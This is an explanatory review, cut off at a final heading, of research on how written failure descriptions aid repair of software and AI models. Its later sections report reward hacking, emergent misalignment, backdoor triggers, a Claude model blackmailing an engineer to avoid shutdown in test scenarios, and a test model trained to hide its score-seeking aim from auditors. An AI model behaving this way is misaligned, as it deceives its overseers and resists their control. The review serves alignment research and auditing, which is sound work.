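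One of the best-rated Eclipse reports shows that a good report may need little explanation. It contained a short program and two instructions. When the developer runs the program and double-clicks an item in a tree-shaped menu, the item doesn't expand. After disabling one part of the program, the developer can expand it. The report doesn't explain the fault, but the difference shows where to look. All three developers who rated the report gave it full marks.

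These are opinions, and they may not predict how quickly bugs get fixed. When Bettenburg and colleagues compared developers' ratings of 289 reports with how long the bugs stayed open, they found almost no correlation (0.07 at most). An urgent bug may get a quick fix despite a poor report. In a larger sample of 150,000 reports, bugs were fixed sooner in all three projects if the report had a stack trace or was easy to read. This doesn't show that either feature sped up the fixes, since crashes may get more attention.

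### Adding comments to tests

In *The Impact of Test Case Summaries on Bug Fixing Performance*, Panichella, Panichella and colleagues (2016) directly counted the faults people repaired. They recruited seven professional developers and 23 students or researchers. Each person worked on two pieces of Java code of about 60 lines, one for lists of whole numbers and one for fractions. Each piece had five planted faults that few tests could detect. Participants had up to 45 minutes per piece to test the code and fix the faults they found.

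They started with tests that a program called EvoSuite had generated. For one of the two pieces, the tests also had plain-English comments from the researchers' own tool, TestDescriber. The tool runs each test and records which lines of code run and which conditions hold. It then splits names such as "getDescription" into words and fits them into ready-made sentences. The comments describe what the code is for, how much of it each test covers and what each line of the test checks.

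All the tests passed on the faulty code because EvoSuite bases its expected results on what the code currently does. If the fraction code wrongly added 1/2 and 1/3 to get 2/5, for example, EvoSuite would write a test that expects 2/5. A comment might then describe the test as checking whether the sum is 2/5, and a developer who reads it may notice the mistake. Strictly speaking, these comments describe evidence of a failure rather than the failure itself, which the developer still has to spot.

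With comments, the median participant fixed three of the five faults in the list code, compared with two without. For the fraction code, the medians were four and two. Both differences were statistically significant. About 30% of participants with comments fixed all five faults in the list code, and nobody without comments did.

This comes close to the fair comparison because both groups had tests from the same generator, the same faults and the same time limit, and the researchers checked the repairs themselves. Participants didn't know the study was about comments. The comments didn't change the tests, and the tests people handed in covered about as much code with comments as without, so the extra repairs probably came from understanding the tests better.

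The experiment had no group with comments but no tests, so it can't show whether comments could replace tests. It also had no group with neither, but Panichella and colleagues cite earlier experiments, with the same code, faults and generator, in which people given uncommented tests found no more bugs than people who wrote their own. Everyone had the same time limit, so the study didn't measure whether comments save time. Sixty lines is also very little code. In a large program, comments might help more because people have more to read, or they might help less if there are too many of them.

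### Pointing to a fault and explaining it

An explanation may help a developer work out where a fault is or why it happens. *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2020) tested each kind of help separately with 20 developers. They came up with only about two hypotheses per fault, and having a correct one early strongly predicted success. Telling them where the fault was didn't help. Giving them a set of possible hypotheses made them six times more likely to succeed, though with so few people the true figure could be much smaller or larger.

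Hypotheses can also do harm. In a preliminary study, Alaboudi and LaToza found that wrong hypotheses led developers to irrelevant information and blocked their progress. Similarly, the practitioner who decided that a bird classifier was biased towards colour stopped looking.

*Explaining Software Fault Predictions to Spreadsheet Users* (Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways of explaining a suspected fault. The researchers gave 120 people a real company spreadsheet with three faulty formulas. One formula added up rows 8 to 30 of a column when it should have included row 31. A fault-prediction tool highlighted all three formulas, and each participant saw one style of explanation. The participants then wrote what they thought was wrong, and two of the researchers scored the answers from 0 to 2 without knowing which explanation each person had seen.

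| Explanation | What it looked like | Understanding (0–2) | Usability (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | How suspicious the formula is, as a percentage | 1.40 | 67.3 |
| Bar chart | The three features that most affected the score | 1.12 | 68.0 |
| General sentences | "There is an unusual number of references to other cells" | 1.58 | 79.5 |
| Exact explanation | "The reference to cell G31 is missing in this formula" | 1.83 | 82.3 |

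The study measured understanding, usability and trust, but not repair, because nobody had to correct the spreadsheet. The general sentences, which the tool selected automatically, did not significantly beat the bare score on any of the three formulas. The exact explanations, which the researchers wrote by hand, did so on only one. Their high average is also less impressive because they contained the answer. The researchers found that nobody had copied an explanation word for word, but participants could have paraphrased one almost as easily.

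People who saw the bar chart understood the faults least, yet they trusted the tool about as much as people who read the general sentences. Because the tool highlighted only real faults, the study can't show whether an explanation would help people recognise a false alarm or persuade them to change a correct formula.

People with only a score still did fairly well, which suggests that the highlighting itself was useful, although no group worked without it. This differs from the finding that fault locations didn't help developers, probably because a spreadsheet formula is short enough that someone who looks at the right cell can often see what is missing. A faulty line in a program may look fine until the developer understands the rest of the code.

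### Explaining the logs of AI coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results, often over many steps. When it fails, the developer may have to read hundreds of lines of logs. Three studies from 2026 compared raw logs with easier-to-use alternatives.

In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) asked ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs to diagnose three failures each. For one failure they had only the raw log, for another they had the log and an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and for the third they had a report that combined a diagram, a written explanation and recommended fixes.

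*AgentStepper* (2026) tested a debugger of the same name on 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates. Half used raw logs, and the other half used the debugger, which summarises each step in one sentence and shows every change the agent made to the code.

In *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), 20 people answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded agent runs. They answered half the questions using ordinary logs and half using VibeTrace, a tool that draws the agent's steps as a diagram.

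| Study and task | Raw logs | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi, developers finding the cause | 42% in 8.4 min | Chatbot: 68% in 5.2 min; report: 89% in 3.0 min |
| Joshi, non-technical staff finding the cause | 18% in 12.8 min | Chatbot: 52% in 7.1 min; report: 76% in 4.2 min |
| *AgentStepper*, identifying a bug within 12 min | 17% | Debugger: 60% |
| *AgentStepper*, questions about a run (median score) | 64% | Debugger: 67% |
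| Yan and colleagues, questions about runs | 76% in 99.7 s | Diagram: 95% in 44.0 s |

None of these studies soundly tests whether a written explanation leads to a working repair.

Joshi comes nearest to testing written explanations alone, because the chatbot condition adds only text to the log. But each person saw just one failure in each format, so differences in difficulty between failures could have affected the results. Two experts rated the fixes that participants proposed, but nobody ran them. The full report also recommended fixes, which participants could repeat. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It lists one planning failure among the 32 it analysed, but later gives planning failures as 43.8% of the total.

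The gain in *AgentStepper* is large but could easily be due to chance. For each of the two bugs, three of the five people with the debugger found it, compared with one of the six with raw logs. One of the bugs also shows a risk of summarizing logs. The agent tried to change a file and received a message that the change had succeeded, but the file stayed the same. People could see this in the debugger's record of code changes, but a summary based only on the messages would probably have repeated the error.

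Developers seem aware of this risk. Before designing VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents. The users doubted the agents' own summaries, which often described actions without evidence that they had happened, and preferred to see the actions themselves. But one person who later tried VibeTrace on a long run opened the three failed steps and then turned to the agent's final summary instead of tracing the rest. There he read that the agent had no tool for writing files. The summary saved him time, and he could check it against the errors he had just read.

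### Finding a fault and checking the fix

These results suggest that written descriptions and examples help at different stages of a repair. Descriptions help a developer decide which fault to work on, where to look and what to suspect. A reproducible case lets the developer confirm the fault and, after changing the code, check that it has gone. In the Eclipse example, a sentence about menu items that don't expand would give the developer a starting point, but they would still need the short program to see the failure and try the fix.

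This would explain why developers ranked steps to reproduce so far above summaries, and why comments helped people who already had tests. Those people could run the code as often as they liked, but they struggled to understand what the tests were checking. Words may matter most for minor bugs. One developer in the 2008 survey said that serious defects get prompt attention, while attention to less important or more obscure ones depends on how clear the report is. No study here compared words and examples at each stage, so this account is plausible but untested.

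Repairing a neural network differs from repairing ordinary software. An explanation of a software fault can name the part that needs to change. Someone who reads that a formula leaves out cell G31 can add the cell. An explanation of a detector's fault, such as "it misses stop signs in snow", names a kind of input, but the detector has no line about snow for the engineer to edit. Its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers that training has adjusted together, so the engineer usually has to retrain it and risk side effects like those in the teddy-bear experiment.

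Checking the fix is also harder. A single test can show that the formula now includes G31, but a detector that finds one snowy sign may miss the next, so the engineer needs to test it on many new photos.

Coding agents combine ordinary software with a neural network, so some of their faults are easy to fix by editing the software. Both bugs in *AgentStepper* were in the program code around the language model. In Joshi's collection, 18 of the 32 failures happened when an agent reached its limit on attempts, which somebody could raise. Other faults come from the model's own choices. One person who tried VibeTrace asked an agent to build a meal-planning website, and it picked a visual style he didn't want without consulting him. He had no faulty line to correct, so he returned to the step before the agent began building and told it in writing to settle the design with him first.

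## Failure descriptions written for a language model

Unlike the stop-sign detector, a language model can take a written correction as input. The effect of a correction in the prompt ends with that task, while the effect of training the model on it lasts.

### Notes on a failed attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) tried the first approach. The model attempts a task, and software checks the result. After a failure, the model reads the log of its attempt and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do next time. It then tries again with up to three of these notes in its prompt, while its weights stay the same.

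In one simulated house, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then looked for the lamp on desk 2 and failed. In its note, it attributed the failure to looking for the mug before the lamp, and recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, again took the mug first, then switched on the lamp and succeeded, so the useful part of the note was apparently the lamp's location rather than the diagnosis.

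With notes, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks within 12 rounds, while an agent that just started again stopped improving after six or seven rounds. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the note from that of the log, but a second experiment does. On 100 questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues gave one version of the agent the log of its last attempt and another version both the log and a note reflecting on that attempt. The note raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, though that is only about eight questions. Most studies of human readers don't compare examples plus a description with examples alone, as this experiment does.

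The researchers also tested the parts of the method on 50 hard Rust programming problems. The table shows the share that GPT-4 solved.

| | Without written diagnosis | With written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Without tests | 60% | 52% |
| With tests | 60% | 68% |

Without tests, the model had no way to check whether its program already worked, so it diagnosed faults that weren't there and damaged correct code. With tests but no diagnosis, it detected errors but failed to fix them. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so the pattern is suggestive at best. It resembles the result of the experiment with Java developers, who repaired more faults when their tests came with comments.

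The model wrote its own tests, which limited what the notes could achieve. On one set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, and the whole method lowered accuracy from 80% to 77%. Notes also did not help a much weaker model or an agent shopping on a simulated website.

### Rewriting the prompt

Reflexion's notes apply to one task. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, used failures to improve a prompt, the written instructions that a model receives with every task of a certain kind. Their software, also called GEPA, starts with a short prompt and repeats five steps:

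1. It picks one of the prompts in its pool and runs the system on three training problems.
2. It collects the logs, the scores and any feedback in words, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that a search missed.
3. A language model reads all of this alongside the current prompt, works out which instructions led to success or failure, and writes a new prompt.
4. The system tries the same three problems again. If the average score hasn't risen, the software discards the new prompt.
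5. If the score has risen, the software scores the new prompt on a larger set of problems and adds it to the pool.

When the budget of attempts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the larger set.

The choice in step 1 matters a good deal because it can preserve a lesson that helps with only a few problems. GEPA finds the prompts that do best on each problem in the larger set, drops any that another prompt beats overall, and picks among the rest in proportion to how many problems each one leads on. If one prompt leads on six problems and another on two, GEPA picks the second a quarter of the time, even if the first has a better average.

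One system answers questions by searching twice. Its original prompt contained only an instruction to produce a search query. The revised prompt added a failure to avoid, paraphrasing the original question, and an instruction to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first document gave the population of a parish and the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

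Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 attempts per task. The model was Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and the scores are out of 100.

| Task | Original prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
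| Finding evidence for claims (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Answering without leaking private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Obeying exact instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Mixed maths (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average gain was 9.6 points, against 3.7 for reinforcement learning. The paper's headline claim is that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer attempts than reinforcement learning. That figure matches the IFBench result if you count only the 678 attempts GEPA took to find its best prompt. Over whole runs, GEPA used about 3 to 13 times fewer attempts.

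### What the written diagnosis contributed

The result doesn't show that writing down what went wrong caused the gain, because GEPA also had more information than reinforcement learning, which received only a score for each attempt. In the two tasks where GEPA's lead was largest, HotpotQA and HoVer, its feedback listed the documents that the system still had to find. On competition maths, where reinforcement learning won, a written rule may help less than thousands of rounds of practice.

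Some of the gain came from how GEPA searches for good prompts. With the same diagnosis step, GEPA improved the average on four of the tasks by 12.4 points when it chose which prompt to revise in its usual way, but by only 6.1 when it always revised the best one. On another model, GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA gained 12.2 points, while TextGrad, an earlier program that also revises prompts from written feedback, gained 6.1 with the same feedback.

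None of these comparisons removes only the diagnosis. That would require one version that rewrites the prompt directly from the logs and another that explains the failures first. The older and much smaller *Reflexion* experiments are more informative on this point.

A comparison with worked examples is also only indirect evidence that describing failures helps. MIPROv2, which puts both instructions and examples into its prompts, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 5.6 points, less than half of GEPA's gain, and its prompts were up to nine times as long as GEPA's. But its examples are successful solutions, and nobody tested whether putting the failed attempts in the prompt would work as well as the instructions drawn from them.

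One practical advantage of written lessons over retraining is that they can be used with another model. Prompts that GEPA developed entirely on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points. A company that replaces its model could keep some of the lessons from the old one's failures.

### Asking for the fault during training

Suppose a company wants to train a model on 10,000 programming problems and their solutions, but many of the solutions return the answer that the visible test expects without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A model trained on these solutions will probably learn to do the same.

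The company could replace the bad solutions, but that might be expensive. With inoculation prompting, it instead keeps them and adds to each problem a sentence asking for a solution that passes only the visible test. After training, the company removes the sentence. The model then cheats less than if it had been trained without it.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French. When asked about other subjects, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. In a second run, they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half of the training data and changed nothing else. When tested without that sentence, the model never answered in Spanish. Adding a similar sentence to the French half had the opposite effect.

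The proposed explanation is that training changes a model only as far as the examples differ from what it would have done anyway. A model that has been told to speak Spanish is already likely to answer in Spanish, so training on a Spanish answer changes its general behavior little. Without that instruction, the model has to become more likely to speak Spanish in general to fit the data.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, put this into a rough formula. Once the sentence is gone, the change in the unwanted behaviour is

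k × (level in the training answers − level the untrained model shows when given the sentence)

where k measures how far a change learned with the sentence carries over to prompts without it. Say all the training solutions cheat, k is 1, and the untrained model never cheats unless asked. Ordinary training would raise its cheating rate by 100 percentage points. If the added sentence already makes the untrained model cheat 80% of the time, training raises the rate by only 20. In a small test with traits such as playfulness and brevity, k was usually close to 1.

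The formula implies that the sentences that most strongly provoke the fault before training work best. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. In the fifth, the untrained model ignored every request to cheat, so the formula predicts no benefit, yet adding the requests still reduced cheating after training. Perhaps the model learned to follow the requests during training, but the explanation is clearly incomplete.

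### Changing only the sentence

These experiments isolate the effect of words unusually well because researchers can change one sentence, keep the training answers the same and measure what happens. But when people received a description of an AI's weak spots, they often received accuracy figures, photos or advice as well.

Tan and colleagues used this control on emergent misalignment, an effect in which a model trained on a narrow fault begins to misbehave broadly. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start expressing hostility to humans. Including the statement that "the code you write often has a subtle error of some sort" in the training prompt greatly reduced the broader misbehaviour. A placebo prompt that had almost the same wording, but mentioned users' frequent requests for code instead of the errors, didn't work.

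Wichers and colleagues ran a similar check on a spurious correlation. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews on data in which all the reviews that mentioned ambience were favourable and no others were. The test data reversed this pattern. The best sentence about ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data. Sentences that made the same claim about food or shoe size did much worse, so the description had to name the right feature.

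The prompt didn't have to describe the failure, though. In the programming experiment, Wichers and colleagues also tried replacing the request to cheat with an example of a cheating solution, which was among the best prompts they tested. They also cite work that uses persona vectors to push a model's activations towards the unwanted trait during training, which needs no sentence in the prompt. These methods may all work by putting the model into the faulty state, and a sentence is just an easy way to do that.

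The sentence can be vague about some things. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 samples of insecure code whose prompts contained a secret trigger, and 6,000 samples of secure code whose prompts did not. The model then misbehaved when a prompt contained the trigger. A sentence about behaving maliciously only when "an unusual token" appeared largely prevented this, even though it didn't identify the trigger. Sentences that didn't mention a trigger at all were much less effective. Someone who suspects a hidden trigger but can't find it could therefore write a useful description.

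In other cases, small differences in wording mattered a lot. Wichers and colleagues wanted to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers to maths problems. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct helped, but changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit. Telling it during training to praise the user reduced its praise but not its agreement, so a developer who described the problem as flattery would have fixed only the tone.

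### Faults that return under another prompt

Inoculation requires the developer to know about the fault before training. Both teams tested it only on models that learned by imitating fixed answers, not on models trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from their own attempts. In two of the settings, early results suggested that the protection weakens as training continues.

The more serious problem is that inoculation may not remove the fault. Wichers and colleagues checked six models and found that inoculation made two of them more likely to show the unwanted behaviour when asked for it. Tan and colleagues found that several prompts could bring back the broad misbehaviour in models inoculated against it. One of those prompts had not appeared in training and did not ask for anything malicious.

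*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same weakness. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant", then tested it under various prompts. It behaved badly under some of them, including a benign one. A developer who tested the model only without a special prompt could conclude that the sentence had prevented the fault, when it had only confined the fault to certain contexts. This makes it especially important to use a varied held-out test that whoever chose the sentence has not seen.

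### Documents that cause the failure they describe

Descriptions of a fault can also make a model more likely to show it. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers had a model write two large sets of documents, one in which Claude often engaged in reward hacking and one in which it never did. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no examples of it. The researchers then trained models on one set or the other and gave them tasks designed to elicit cheating.

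| Model | Before | After documents in which Claude cheats | After documents in which it never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Words related to reward hacking appeared about equally often in the two sets, so the difference probably came from the documents' claims about Claude. However, one of the other models showed no increase after the first set, and the smallest model showed no decrease after the second.

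The documents also affected how the models reasoned. References to seeking reward appeared in the largest model's written reasoning 0.5% of the time at first, 7.3% after the documents in which Claude cheats, and 2.2% after those in which it doesn't. Hu and colleagues think the smaller increase occurred because some of the documents in which Claude doesn't cheat argued that following users' wishes is the best way to maximise reward.

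The training used 92 million to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words), so a few incident reports on the web would presumably have a much weaker effect. Later training of the kind that companies use removed nearly all of the worst behaviour, such as tampering with the code that graded the model's work, but some smaller changes remained. The experiment had no group trained on examples of cheating, so it doesn't show whether descriptions are more or less dangerous than examples.

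### A condition or a fact about the model

One possible reason a sentence about cheating prevented it in one experiment and encouraged it in the other is that inoculation asks for the behaviour, whereas the documents report it as something Claude does. This can't be the whole reason, because statements have also worked as inoculations. One was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". For the restaurant reviews, stating that reviews mentioning ambience scored higher worked better than telling the model to score them higher.

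The sentence's position in training seems a better explanation. In inoculation, the sentence comes before the answer that the model learns to give. The model learns what to do when it sees the sentence, and the developer then removes it. In the documents, the model learns to produce the description itself. It learns the description as a fact about Claude, which still applies after training.

This is an inference from separate experiments with different models, and nobody has tested it directly. A direct test would use one sentence about cheating and one set of flawed solutions. Some models would see the sentence before each solution, others would learn it from documents, and the researchers would compare how often each group cheated when the sentence wasn't in the prompt. Until then, a developer who wants to use a failure description in training should probably put it in the prompt and avoid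 training the model to repeat it.

### Good conduct with and without reasons

Anthropic later had to repair a failure in its own Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about fictional AIs. In one test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This fits with Hu and colleagues' finding that a model's behaviour can follow the descriptions of AI in its training documents.

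The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. This reduced average misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts after instructing the model to think about honesty, human oversight and similar principles, and removed those instructions before training. The AI again behaved well but explained its ethical reasons more fully. Training on these transcripts reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

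Both sets consisted of examples, and the second also included reasons, so this isn't a comparison of words with examples. It does suggest that an example teaches more when it includes the reasons for an action. The explanations were part of the answers that users see, not private reasoning. The instructions may also have improved the answers in other ways, so the reasons may not account for all of the improvement.

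In the most efficient training data, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma, and Claude gave advice in line with its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. About 3 million tokens of this advice produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of the temptation transcripts. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, which matters because training on scenarios close to the test can improve the test score without fixing the underlying problem.

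The quality of the advice made a large difference. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that any of this would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

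A principle such as "be honest with the people you work for" tells the model how to behave but doesn't identify where it goes wrong, so it isn't a failure description. The stories that helped weren't specifically about blackmail either. Anthropic's researchers did use a failure description earlier, when they produced the advice data. They gave a model the constitution and a short summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. That model then listed relevant principles and wrote scenarios to test them, and the model under repair learned from the resulting advice. The researchers measured what the rewriting steps contributed, but not whether the advice would have worked as well without the failure description. Automated alignment researchers, AI agents that look for repairs themselves, can also start from a short definition of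 a failure.

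## Reading a model's internal states in words during an audit

Anthropic's researchers could summarise the blackmail problem because the behaviour appeared in their tests. But a model could also give acceptable answers for reasons its developers would reject, and hide those reasons when asked. An alignment audit looks for such hidden aims. The auditor's report also describes a failure, but the auditor has no obvious errors to start from.

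### A model trained to please its grader

Researchers can check an audit only if they already know what is wrong with the model. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test model built for this purpose. Companies train chatbots partly by having another AI, called a reward model, score their answers. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate.

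The researchers planted the fault in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained it on AI-written documents that presented the biases as real, including documents about a made-up University of Oxford study. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 biases. The model also exploited biases outside those 47. Only the prospect of a high score connects these behaviours, so the researchers concluded that the model was pursuing the score itself.

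At first the model readily admitted this. The researchers then trained it to conceal its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. When an auditor asked why there was chocolate in a sushi recipe, the model gave a vague answer about depth of flavour. "It puts chocolate in recipes" describes a group of failures, but the auditor also has to find out what causes them.

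### Four teams and one missing data set

Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After some open-ended work, each team was given one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

The three teams that could look through a sample of the training data gave the right answer, and the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed. The teams also chatted with the model, asked it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy), and started its answers for it in the hope that it would reveal something. The successful teams worked out the answer after they found the small set of documents about the biases. They could then read the list of biases there or ask the model about them.

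The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The tool is trained to rebuild each activation accurately while using few features at once. Training doesn't name the features, so a person or a language model has to read the texts in which a feature is most active and write a label for it.

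This is much like naming a slice from 20 photos, and it has a similar weakness. People usually test a label by checking whether it predicts where the feature will be active in other text. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label can pass this test by describing something that just tends to occur alongside what the feature represents.

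The winning team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the features that the sentence activated until they found one for reward-model biases. The texts that activated this feature included the documents the team needed.

Anthropic later tried the same sentence in a search tool that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning, and the tool found the documents just as well. Both the sentence and the documents are about unwanted AI behaviour, so the team may not have needed the activations. The activations were more useful when the researchers started from an omelette recipe in which the model had included chocolate. Searching for similar documents found only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model biases. Switching these features on and off showed that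 they helped cause the model to add the chocolate.

The experiment had only four teams and one model, too few to rank auditing methods. Real faults also may not come from a small set of documents that explicitly describe them.

### Agents that can repeat the audit

People can attempt this audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start each attempt with no memory of the last, so researchers can give some agents a tool, withhold it from others and compare their success rates. Later in 2025, Anthropic tested an auditing agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its features.

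A single agent found the hidden aim 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, as some of the practitioners examining the bird classifier did. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

Pooling helped, but less than it would have if the runs had succeeded independently. At a 13% success rate, four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Either the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the correct finding was hard to pick out from the others. Success rates with and without pooling may also be lower for other models, because the researchers used the same test model while developing the agent.

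### Turning an activation into text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the labelled features with ordinary prose. Its tool, the natural language autoencoder, has two parts that both start as copies of the model under study.

The writer receives an activation in its prompt, in a place where a word would normally go, and produces four or five short pieces of text. The reconstructor, which uses only the earlier layers of the model, reads this text and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation, z is the text and R(z) is the rebuilt activation, training tries to minimise the average of

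‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. This is the reconstruction loss.

Training had two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be using to predict the next word. The writer learned to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses. In the second stage, the writer produced its own texts, and reinforcement learning made texts that led to close reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor kept learning from the same texts. Training also penalized the writer for drifting too far from its original style.

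The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is

1 − (reconstruction loss ÷ loss from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.8 and the reconstructor's loss is 0.24, the fraction is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. Perfect reconstruction would score 1. The fraction was usually 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage, and the finished tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

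### Why a close reconstruction can come from false text

The loss does not require the text to be true. If the writer always put "tropical beach" for activations about snow, and the reconstructor learned to turn "tropical beach" back into those activations, the reconstruction could be perfect. Šekrst and Geld describe the problem as identifying a state without explaining it.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained two natural language autoencoders on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's ordinary guesses about each snippet, and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. By the end of training, they explained almost the same fraction of variance, 0.70 and 0.68. A judge rated 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims as plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's.

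The false guesses were still partly informative, because they usually stayed near the topic and quoted the snippet's last word correctly. That word may be enough for much of the reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner kept only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, which describes the end of the snippet, the fraction was still 0.67.

Training removes some useless text. In another version, Zhang and Turner ended every guess with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, which disappeared early in the second stage. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the activation can survive training because it helps the reconstructor.

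Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the text or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. This is some evidence that the text's ordinary meaning matters and that the writer doesn't rely on a code hidden in the wording.

The researchers also edited the text readings. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, the readings at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" instead, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and produced the intended kind of rhyme about half the time. The reading therefore reflected something that influenced the next line, even though it also quoted lines that weren't in the prompt.

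### What the readings added to the audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the test model with the 52 biases. They had agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit it with different sets of tools. To succeed, an agent had to show that the model had learned that its odd behaviours exploited known errors in reward models. The researchers trained both the sparse autoencoder and the natural language autoencoder on general text that didn't include the invented documents.

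Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports how often agents found the root cause without access to training data. Agents with text readings succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while those without them succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding text readings |
|---|---|
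| None | Success rose from under 3% to 12–15% |
| Early training documents only, including the invented ones | No benefit, because search alone worked well |
| All training data | Success rate rose |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the activations across the answer and found text that linked the behaviour to known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, with or without training data. They had features for individual behaviours, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

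Agents that could search only the early training documents did better than agents that could search everything. The agents with full access usually looked in the later training data, where they expected to find the cause. The restricted agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once, and the text readings were close to a distraction for them.

The readings also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. They mainly helped agents explain behaviours they had already noticed.

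This is good evidence that text readings can reveal a planted cause when an auditor has no training data, though most audits still failed. The researchers also had help choosing which layer to read, because earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Readings from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea behind them, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The writer also began as a copy of the test model, so it had already learned from the invented documents and may have drawn on that memory as well as the activation. This makes the readings weaker evidence about any single activation, but it doesn't make the tool less useful, since an auditor could copy a real model in the same way.

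All of this comes from one planted fault, although *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) had already released 56 models with hidden behaviours for comparing audit tools.

### The user who was "really" Russian

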